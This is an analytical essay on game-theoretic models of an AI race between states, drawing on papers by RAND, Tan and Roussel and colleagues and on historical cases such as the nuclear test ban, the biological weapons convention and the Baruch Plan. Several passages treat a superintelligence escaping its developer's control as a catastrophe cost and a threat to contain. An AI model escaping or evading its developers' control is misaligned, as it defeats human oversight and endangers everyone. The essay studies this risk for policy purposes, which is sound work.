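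*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, treats that trade-off directly. Let *V* be the value of winning safely, *D* the harm from losing control and *q* the chance of losing control, and let the value of a world in which nobody builds be 0. Racing alone is worth

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*

and is worse than mutual restraint if *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, because building a bomb is different from firing it, whereas building a dangerous AI and "firing" it are the same act. By the formula, Ash's 50 per cent is the right figure only for someone who thinks that a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

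The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. It can still prevent mutual restraint. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 per cent, victory is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, and two racing states are equally likely to win. If defeat is worth −1, a state does better to hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If defeat is worth −5, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. A government that greatly fears its rival may therefore race even though it agrees that mutual restraint is best.

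### Why a greater catastrophe might not slow a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, less than a half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and war. Despite its title, the report does not claim that the race is always a prisoner's dilemma.

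When both develop steadily, each gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* on average. A country that accelerates alone gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Its gain from breaking ranks is the difference:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If the gain is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is negative, they are in a trust dilemma. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain is then 16 − *c*, so a shared cost of 10 leaves a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 20 creates a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues at RAND therefore agree with Katzke and Futerman on what has to be weighed. Katzke and Futerman are sure that the danger weighs more. Abraham and colleagues leave that open and expect countries to go on accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have some way to coordinate.

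If a country expects its rival to accelerate, the shared harm *c* does not affect its choice. With the same figures, steady development is then worth 44 − *c* and acceleration is worth 60 − *c*. Acceleration is better by 16 whether *c* is 10 or ten million, because the rival's acceleration alone causes all of the harm.

In the ozone game, too, another country's emissions did not affect a country's choice, but the result was restraint, because a country could always protect itself a little by cutting its own emissions. In the RAND model, a state that stops while its rival races prevents no damage. For a state in this position, the severity of the shared catastrophe therefore matters less than how much of it the state could prevent by its own restraint. Abraham and colleagues mention that two racers might be more dangerous than one, and if so, restraint would again reduce the danger.

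*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) centres on the same cancellation. It considers a race already under way, in which each player assumes that the other will keep accelerating and the loser gets almost nothing. In a simplified version, let *q* be the chance that whoever deploys first loses control, which does harm *D* to each player, and let *V* be the value of a safe victory.

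Deploying first: (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*

Letting the rival deploy first: −*qD*

The difference between going first and going second is (1 − *q*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*. With *V* at 100 and *q* at 10 per cent, going first is worth 90 more than going second, however bad the catastrophe. Once *D* is above 900, deploying does more harm than good on average even to the player who deploys, yet both players still try to go first. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He expects smaller disasters to leave the race unchanged too, because the prize would still be there.

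He proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for up to 2*D*, the total damage to both players, and guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. Liability might work between companies under one government, but nobody could collect such a sum from a superpower. Tan accepts that nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction, but argues that the threat could still deter beforehand. Sharing the prize is more promising between states because it shrinks the winner's advantage, though the loser would have to believe that the winner would share it.

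Tan contrasts his model with RAND's, in which countries choose before the race begins. His result holds only if each side treats the other's acceleration as settled. If a rival might stop in response, stopping can prevent some of the catastrophe.

Two other recent models show what happens when the shared danger is left out. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus the rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" ψ. The reasoning is that defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. A state that pauses lowers its own score, so safety sinks to the minimum. This fairly describes a government that fears only its rival, but the result comes from leaving accidents out. Even with ψ at 0, where the rival's strength does not matter, a pause would lower the score, because the formula counts only capability. In the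 basic game of Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

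### Winner's advantage against the cost of losing control

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put both dangers into one model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and work out when each prevails. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. One of its seven authors, Leonard Dung, also wrote *Against racing to AGI* with Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Two others are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The formulas are all in an appendix, so a sceptical reader can try different numbers.

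Two states each choose to race or to pause. Five quantities decide what happens.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Winner's advantage: how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory | 0 to 1 |
| *C* | Cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe victory is worth 1 | 0 upwards |
| Δ | Capability gap between the leading and the trailing state | 0 upwards |
| σ | Technological uncertainty: how far luck can outweigh a lead | Above 0 |
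| *s* | Safety | 1 when pausing, 0.85 when racing |

If there is no catastrophe, the winning state gets 1 and the losing state gets 1 − *W*. In a catastrophe both get −*C*. When *W* is 1, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0, and *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, so the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

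The word "pause" is a little misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in their formulas a pausing state can still reach superintelligence first, and if both states pause, one of them reaches it safely. The model therefore compares reckless development with very careful development. It would need a separate payoff to represent a treaty under which nobody ever built a superintelligence.

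If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

which is one half when they are level. A state that races against a pausing rival gains a boost equal to a head start of 1 − *s*, or 0.15. When two level states face an uncertainty of σ = 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues then find the values of *C* at which a state switches from racing to pausing. Let *k* = (1 − *s*)/σ, and let *P*(lose) be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause as well if

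*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*k*)) × *P*(lose) − 1

This is their equation 3. Their equation 6 gives the condition for pausing even though the rival is racing:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*k*) − 1) × *P*(lose) − 1

Rearranged, the first condition is that pausing is better when 0.15 × (1 + *C*) is at least 0.39 × *W*. The 0.15 is the chance that a racer's victory ends in catastrophe, which forfeits the prize, worth 1, and adds the cost *C*. The 0.39 is the share of a racer's victories that it owes to racing, since it wins 82 times in a hundred and would have won 50 of those anyway. The second condition is much harder to meet. A state that pauses against a racer cuts its own chance of victory from 50 to 18 per cent, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the racer will probably win.

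The two thresholds for each state divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states do best to pause. In Trust, each will pause if the other does, as in a trust dilemma. In Preemption, a world that includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the trailing one races to catch up.

### A worked example with two equal states

The table shows what a state can expect for three values of *C* when it is exactly level with its rival. Here σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, so the loser gets nothing.

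| Cost *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 3, each does best to copy the other. When *C* is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races, though the difference between −1.04 and −1.08 is small.

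A mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is 1.59 times as bad as defeat. Once it is 8.86 times as bad, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. If the winner's advantage falls, both thresholds fall too.

| Winner's advantage *W* | A mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches | Pausing pays against a racer once *C* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
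| 0 | any value | any value |

For two equal states, a mutual pause is stable only if 1 + *C* is at least 2.59 times *W*, and pausing alone requires 1 + *C* to be at least 9.86 times *W*. So a government can become readier to pause either because it fears the technology more (a higher *C*) or because it fears defeat less (a lower *W*). At *C* = 0, when a state loses only the prize in a catastrophe, a mutual pause is still stable if *W* is below about 0.39.

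When *W* is 0, the states are in much the same position as governments were over CFCs. Neither state minds which of them has the technology, and each wants only to avoid harm, so pausing is best at any *C*. Roussel and colleagues do not make this comparison with ozone. The cases differ in that giving up CFCs cost money, while a pause in the model only slows a state down.

Cooperation also needs less trust as *C* rises. With *W* at 1 and *C* at 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. The threshold falls to 48 per cent at *C* = 3 and 3 per cent at *C* = 8. Two governments may therefore need elaborate inspections if they think a catastrophe would be somewhat worse than defeat, but hardly any if they think it would be many times worse.

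### How much rests on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in a survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to comparably bad outcomes. These researchers were judging the overall risk from AI. The figure in the model should be the extra risk created when a state races instead of taking every precaution, which nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pausing state runs no risk at all.

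The result is sensitive to the assumed risk of racing. If that risk is 5 per cent, a mutual pause needs a *C* of 2.93 instead of 1.59, but pausing against a racer needs only 5.16 instead of 8.86. The second threshold falls because *s* sets both the danger and the speed that a state gains by accepting it, so safer racing is also slower. If a state could keep the whole speed advantage and still cut the risk to 5 per cent, the thresholds would rise to 6.77 and about 32. Arguments about how bad a catastrophe would be would then be unlikely to persuade a government to pause if it trusted its engineers to race safely.

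The uncertainty σ matters almost as much. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then does less to improve the chance of winning the race. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that teams take more care when they know less. This suggests that governments may be most willing to agree while nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that they will become less willing as the method becomes clear.

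A real race also lasts for years, while the states in this model choose once. Abraham and colleagues studied a repeated version, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p* and both countries then collect the ordinary returns from their AI. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 10, a country gained 6 by accelerating alone. If *p* is 0.9, steady development by both is still stable as long as it earns each of them at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If *p* is 0.5, it has to earn at least 6 more, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems closer.

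Repetition also makes punishment possible. Each country can promise to develop steadily until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. When AGI is far off, this threat supports cooperation as long as both countries do better by developing steadily than by both accelerating. The threat is useless if neither country can detect the other's acceleration. It also weakens as the last round approaches, because a country that expects to win soon need not fear later retaliation.

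Governments act on the catastrophe they expect, which may be very different from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by over 30,000 people, the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI summit that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are signs of concern, but *C* is the ratio of the catastrophe to the value of winning. If officials have also come to expect more from superintelligence, *C* may have stayed the same or fallen. Roussel and colleagues also cite polls, but these are mostly of Americans, whose views do not determine Beijing's policy.

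The model also gives both states the same *C*. Suppose instead that one government puts it at 10 and the other at 1, with the rest of the example unchanged. The first then pauses and the second races, whatever the other does, so the state that worries less races alone. Each government would therefore like its rival to be more frightened of AI, which gives each a reason to suspect the other's warnings. Evidence that both can check for themselves, such as a shared test of how a system behaves, would probably do more than speeches to bring their estimates together.

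A further difficulty arises when one state is ahead. Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2, somewhat more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, and that *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1 as before. The leader now does best to pause even against a racer once *C* reaches 1.35, compared with 8.86 when the two were level. On these assumptions, Aschenbrenner is right that a long lead makes it easier to be cautious. But the trailing state will not join a pause until *C* reaches 3.56, because its chance of winning is 12 per cent if both states are careful and 38 per cent if it races while the leader is careful. When *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Denial measures that widen the gap would thus make it safer for the leader to slow down but harder to get its rival to do the same.

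Sharing the gains would help. If the leader could credibly guarantee the trailing state's security and a share of the benefits, reducing *W* to 0.5, the trailing state would join a pause at a *C* of 1.28. This is close to the prize-sharing that Tan recommends.

Each of these results assumes that a state can find out whether its rival has paused. Katzke and Futerman explain why this is hard, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control treaties are rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting. The problem is worst when a technology is widespread in ordinary life and its military and civilian versions look alike, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

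They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy yet depends on it. But they admit that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. Satellites also cannot show whether a large data centre is being used to build superintelligence or to train a company's next commercial model. Inspectors would probably have to learn what the chips were computing, which is what a government or company would least want a rival to know.

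## Test bans and biological weapons: cases with both dangers

Twentieth-century governments often gave up some uses of a dangerous weapon and kept others, whereas most models of an AI race let a state choose only between racing and holding back. Which uses governments gave up is evidence of whether they were responding to the danger from the weapon itself or from a rival that held it. Nuclear tests, biological weapons and the atomic bomb all threatened the states that owned them and promised an advantage over a rival.

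### Nuclear tests in the air and underground

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as large as the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all testing.

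Winds carry the finest fallout around the world, much as they carry CFCs, and rain brings it down on pasture. Americans learned that their milk contained strontium-90, a radioactive element that bones absorb in place of calcium. Some of it came from American tests and would have been there even if the Soviet Union had never built a bomb. But designers also learned from each test how to make warheads lighter and more powerful, so a government that stopped testing while its rival went on could expect to fall behind.

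Public concern about fallout moved both superpowers to suspend nuclear tests in November 1958, before there was any treaty, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and by April 1962 the United States was testing in the atmosphere too. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Negotiators in Moscow then agreed on a treaty in only twelve days. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests a similar opening move for AI, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. He uses the Cold War term for this approach, graduated reciprocation.

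The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, explains that the treaty allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's territory. A state may therefore test underground even if the debris contaminates its own land.

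The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) lists all known nuclear tests up to September 1996, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Country | In the air, in space or under water | Underground | Joined the 1963 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 815 | Yes |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | Yes |
| Britain | 21 | 24 | Yes |
| France | 50 | 160 | No |
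| China | 23 | 22 | No |
| India | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Total | 530 | 1,518 | |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 457 tests above ground or under water before the treaty took effect and none afterwards. But they did not test less overall. Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* counts 499 tests by all countries before the signing, or about 28 a year. If the Acronym Institute's total of 2,048 is right, about 1,550 followed, or 47 a year. The split is approximate because lists of early tests differ. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s.

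Fallout did decline. The Ploughshares Fund's *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* reports that people's exposure to radiation worldwide began to approach natural levels. It credits the treaty with a norm that also influenced countries outside it. France stopped testing in the air in 1974 and China in 1980, although neither had joined, and North Korea has tested only underground.

In the notation of the ozone game, a state gains from restraint when the harm it does to itself, *b*, is greater than the cost of giving the technology up, *c*, plus the protection it would lose against its rival, *h*. For a ban on all tests, *h* was large. For a ban on tests in the air it was small, because designers could learn most of what they wanted from underground tests. Underground testing made the ban easier to accept, as substitutes did for the ban on CFCs. The military could no longer watch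 how large explosions high in the atmosphere affected missiles and radar, and the physicist Edward Teller opposed the treaty partly for that reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests.

Ease of detection may also explain why the treaty banned tests in the air but not underground. Fallout harms people in other countries, but it also lets them detect the test. Any government could detect a Soviet test in the air by sampling the wind outside the Soviet Union, whereas a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, in 1962 and 1963 Kennedy sought a ban on all tests, but the two sides could not agree on the number of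 inspections. The Americans came down to seven a year, and the Soviets offered three. Because the tests that did the harm were also the easiest to detect, we cannot tell from the treaty alone which fact mattered more.

Later events suggest verification was only part of the obstacle. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators accepted, in principle, monitoring stations on their territory and some form of inspection. The Reagan administration still declined to resume the talks in 1982, and its officials said the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. Governments signed a ban on all tests in 1996. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

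The harm to the testing state was also less evenly spread than the word "owner" suggests. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, most test sites were on the lands of indigenous peoples, far from the capitals of the governments that used them. Those people suffered the worst fallout for years, but the tests continued. Pressure for a treaty grew when fallout contaminated milk in American cities.

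### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet programme

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943 and later stockpiled anthrax and several other agents. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. He ordered the disposal of the stockpile and limited research to defence.

In his announcement, Nixon argued that the effects of biological weapons would be huge, unpredictable and perhaps impossible to control, and that they might cause epidemics around the world. A returning soldier could bring home an infection that his own state had released on its enemy, so the danger would lie partly in the technology. Nixon's advisers also thought the weapons added little to American power, because the country could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. But biological weapons were comparatively cheap, and American research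 might show poorer states how to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed this argument on officials.

American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a single aircraft carrying biological weapons could infect people across a very large area, but the weapons were worth much less to a country that had hydrogen bombs. In the notation above, *h* was close to zero for the United States and *b* was not, so Washington had reason to give up the weapons regardless of what Moscow did, as it had with CFCs.

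Nixon treated chemical weapons differently, promising that the United States would not be the first to use lethal ones but keeping the stockpile. The Global Governance Forum (2024) notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had linked chemical and biological weapons after the horrors of the First World War. In 1968 Britain proposed separating them, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, but a convention banning chemical weapons outright did not follow until 1993.

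Biological and chemical weapons are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison among these cases, since the same governments discussed both in the same forum. Governments gave up biological weapons first, which were more dangerous to their owner and less useful in battle. Gas can blow back on the troops who release it, but it does not multiply or spread from person to person, and commanders could plan around it. Ease of inspection cannot explain the order, since it would probably have led governments to ban gas first. A chemical arsenal needs large factories and stockpiles, which inspectors can look for, while a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no system for monitoring or enforcement, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out.

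The convention's prohibition also depends on intentions. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* quotes the convention's first article, which covers agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and from outside it may look just like one that grows anthrax for a bomb.

The Soviet Union used this cover soon after signing the convention, when it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons alongside the armed forces. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people who lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the cause until President Boris Yeltsin did in 1992. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls the Soviet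 programme the largest ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons.

Sverdlovsk shows that a government may keep a weapon that has harmed its own people. Moscow weighed the dangers differently from Washington. Scientists who later left the Soviet programme recalled hearing that the American renunciation was a sham, and without inspections nobody could prove to a suspicious superior that it was real. Soviet leaders may also have thought the danger manageable. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attacker can hope to confine it to the target, and vaccination gives a population some protection against smallpox. As a state gets better at protecting its own people, a germ weapon becomes more like a conventional weapon, which mainly endangers the enemy.

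*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that treaties like this one matter even when states violate them. Only Syria had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not openly admit to working on them. Because the Soviet programme was secret, it did not set off an open race, and the United States did not restart its own programme. If the American government had thought the danger lay only in its rival and not in the weapons themselves, it would probably have restarted its programme as evidence of Soviet cheating grew.

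### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb was a harder case because nobody could separate its harm from its military value. Inkstick, an online magazine on security, describes a movement among scientists for world control of nuclear energy that began before the first test in July 1945. These scientists expected several states to have the bomb soon and eventually use it, so removing any one rival would not have ended the danger.

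In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the United Nations find ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many proposals started from the "dual nature" of nuclear energy, since the same materials could feed a power station or a bomb. An American committee therefore recommended an international authority that would itself run the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. A government that opened its own mine or plant would then reveal its intentions, whatever it claimed.

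Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He had added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls.

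Both plans aimed for a world without national atomic arsenals, but they differed over which country would bear the risk during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its atomic project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check on a secret Soviet project.

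This resembled a trust dilemma, except that the two sides could not act at the same time, and each proposed that the other go first.

A majority of the commission endorsed the American approach, and the Soviet Union twice rejected the commission's reports. Shils wrote soon after, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, that nearly two years of work had ended without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

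The order of steps may have mattered less than it seemed. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall, one of the critics of racing quoted earlier, argues that Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. If so, no sequence would have satisfied Stalin, because he did not prefer international control to a Soviet bomb. Soviet officials described the plan as an American scheme to keep a monopoly, and it did not help that the United States tested two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the talks.

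The test ban did not require this kind of trust. Both superpowers could stop testing on the same day, each could monitor the air for signs of cheating, and either could withdraw on three months' notice and resume. A state that obeyed while its rival cheated would have lost little. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the 1968 treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping the bomb from anyone else. The first condition was not met in 1946, when only one side had the bomb.

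### Great-power rivalry as an explanation

The political scientist Nathan Sears offered a general theory of why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. In his account, macrosecuritization, which calls for common measures on humanity's behalf, competes with appeals to national security, which call for national power. The outcome depends on the great powers because no world government can act for humanity. They can act together when they agree that humanity is at stake, but when they are rivals, they fear each other more than the common danger.

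Sears named three conditions that tip the balance: how stable the distribution of power is, what domestic groups want and how much influence they have over the government, and what leaders believe about the threats. Of the ten cases he considered, he studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the biological weapons treaty from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. According to Belfield, Sears counted the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole among the cases in which the great powers agreed on extraordinary action. He counted international control of atomic energy, climate change, the abolition of nuclear weapons, AI and biodiversity loss as failures.

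The theory fits 1946 well. The Americans had just acquired a nuclear monopoly, the balance of power was changing fast, and mistrust was growing. The theory is harder to apply to the agreements, because the United States and the Soviet Union were still bitter rivals when they signed the biological convention. Stability may explain the signing better than friendship, since by 1972 each had long been able to destroy the other. The same is true of the test ban, which is not among the ten cases. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because a consensus among great powers cannot explain an agreement if the agreement is the main evidence for that consensus. Sears's three conditions avoid this problem only if a researcher can measure them before knowing the result.

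Belfield doubted two of Sears's judgements. He asked whether the biological convention should count as a success when the Soviets cheated on such a scale, and he thought the limits on missile defence were an excellent example of consensus between great powers. With only ten cases, changing one or two matters. If the biological convention is a failure, Sears loses the success he studied most closely, but it still needs explaining why the United States gave up its biological weapons and did not go back to them.

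### Appeals to time and appeals to humanity

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, explain the failures without relying on rivalry. They argue that modern politics assumes that time goes on indefinitely, and that a system of sovereign states could not be justified without this assumption. Calling something a threat to humanity's existence implies that humanity's time may run out, so an appeal to save humanity becomes an attack on that system. Officials who work within the system respond by "eternalizing" the danger, coming to regard nuclear weapons or climate change as something the world can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this in the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on the climate from 1987 to 1992.

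The climate debates are a useful test because they overlapped with the end of the Cold War. If rivalry were the main obstacle, governments should have done much better on climate as the rivalry faded. But in the same years, the same sovereign states agreed to phase out CFCs through the Montreal Protocol and its first two amendments. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could reply that ozone never became a question about the end of humanity, since negotiators could treat it as a matter of chemicals and deadlines. This is plausible, and it resembles Levy's suggestion that treating ozone as a public health problem had helped. However, the cost of the alternatives explains the contrast between ozone and climate more simply, without a theory of time.

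Rendall gives time a more practical role. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity at all. By the time most agreed that it did, armies, alliances and industries had formed around it, and it had become hard to give up. Deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer, but if it fails, the war would be far worse, and much of the harm would fall on people who are not yet born. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, a president in office for eight years would face a risk of about 8 per cent, while the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. A country can therefore face a greater risk than any one of its governments does. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems.

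He suspects that AI could follow the same path if the danger of losing control persists for many years but looks small in any one of them. The test-ban case supports this, because strontium-90 was already in the milk that voters gave their children. Fear of their own weapons seems to restrain states most when the harm is present and visible.

Hobson and Corry object to a different part of Sears's theory. Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same whether the thing to protect is a state or the species. They reply that this logic developed alongside sovereign states and their enemies, and that applying it to the planet may bring secrecy, emergency powers and an unelected global authority. They also point out that people do not create or suffer great dangers equally. The Pacific islanders who lived beside test sites are a clear example.

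The Baruch Plan illustrates the worry that a powerful state may mistake its own interests for everyone's. Baruch spoke for humanity while proposing a transition in which his own country kept the bomb. He may have been sincere, and the scientists behind the original scheme certainly were, but sincerity gave Moscow no protection. Sears seems to have felt some of this difficulty himself, asking in a conversation that Belfield quotes, "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" Lewis-Jones (2025) concludes in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that states will protect humanity's survival only if they come to see it as part of their own national security.

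### What governments gave up and what they kept

| Technology | What governments restricted | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Tests in the air, in space and under water (1963) | Underground tests |
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more states (1968) | The arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers |
| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiles (1972) | Defensive research and, in the Soviet case, a secret arsenal |
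| Chemical weapons | Use in war (1925) | Stockpiles, until the convention of 1993 |

Governments mostly restricted the part of a technology that also endangered them, and kept the part that mainly endangered their rival. Fallout from a test also reached the country that ran it, a germ could spread back to the country that released it, and another country's first bomb threatened both superpowers. Neither superpower gave up its own warheads, which mainly threatened the other side unless someone fired them.

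Harm to the owner usually coincided with low military value, however, sometimes for the same reason, since a weapon that nobody can control is both dangerous to its owner and of little use to a commander. The cases therefore support the claim that governments accept limits when a technology's harm to themselves outweighs what they would lose against a rival, but they do not show that a large danger to the owner is enough on its own. Hydrogen bombs were more dangerous to their owners than test fallout was, because using them would probably have brought retaliation, yet governments built tens of thousands of them.

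States have also agreed to limit technologies that do not harm their owner, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972. They were trying to escape a security dilemma, in which each feared that the other's defences would force it to build more missiles. But the United States left that treaty in 2002 and the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, while no member of the Partial Test Ban has tested in the air since 1963. McNamara likewise contrasts the collapse of several American–Russian treaties with the survival of the 1968 treaty. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that limits last longer when breaking them would hurt the state that does so.

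Some uses of AI can be separated in the same way. The United States and China have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither gives up much, since a mistaken launch would be a disaster for both. Superintelligence is harder to separate, because the abilities that might let it defeat a rival might also let it escape its developer's control. McNamara adds that nuclear weapons belong to governments and serve one purpose, whereas private companies build AI for almost every purpose, so officials would struggle to agree on which part to forbid.

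The equivalent of an underground test would be a way to gain the military advantage of a superintelligence while containing its dangers. Underground containment was good but not perfect. According to the United Nations, a fully contained explosion releases negligible fallout, but one that vents to the surface can release a great deal. When debris from a Soviet test drifted over Japan in 1965, the US government asked the Soviet government for an explanation, and the matter went no further. A government could tolerate an occasional leak of that kind, but it might not survive the escape of a superintelligence.

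## Where governments, companies and campaigners place the danger of AI

Whether governments look for a contained way to use superintelligence, as they did with nuclear tests, depends partly on where they think its danger lies. Plans, speeches and open letters from 2025 and 2026 give fairly direct evidence of these views. A useful test is which of a speaker's proposals would still make sense if the rival vanished, and which would if only the speaker's own country had the technology.

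### American officials

The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by claiming that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Many of the plan's measures would have little purpose without China as a rival, including proposals to enforce the export controls on chips more strictly, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

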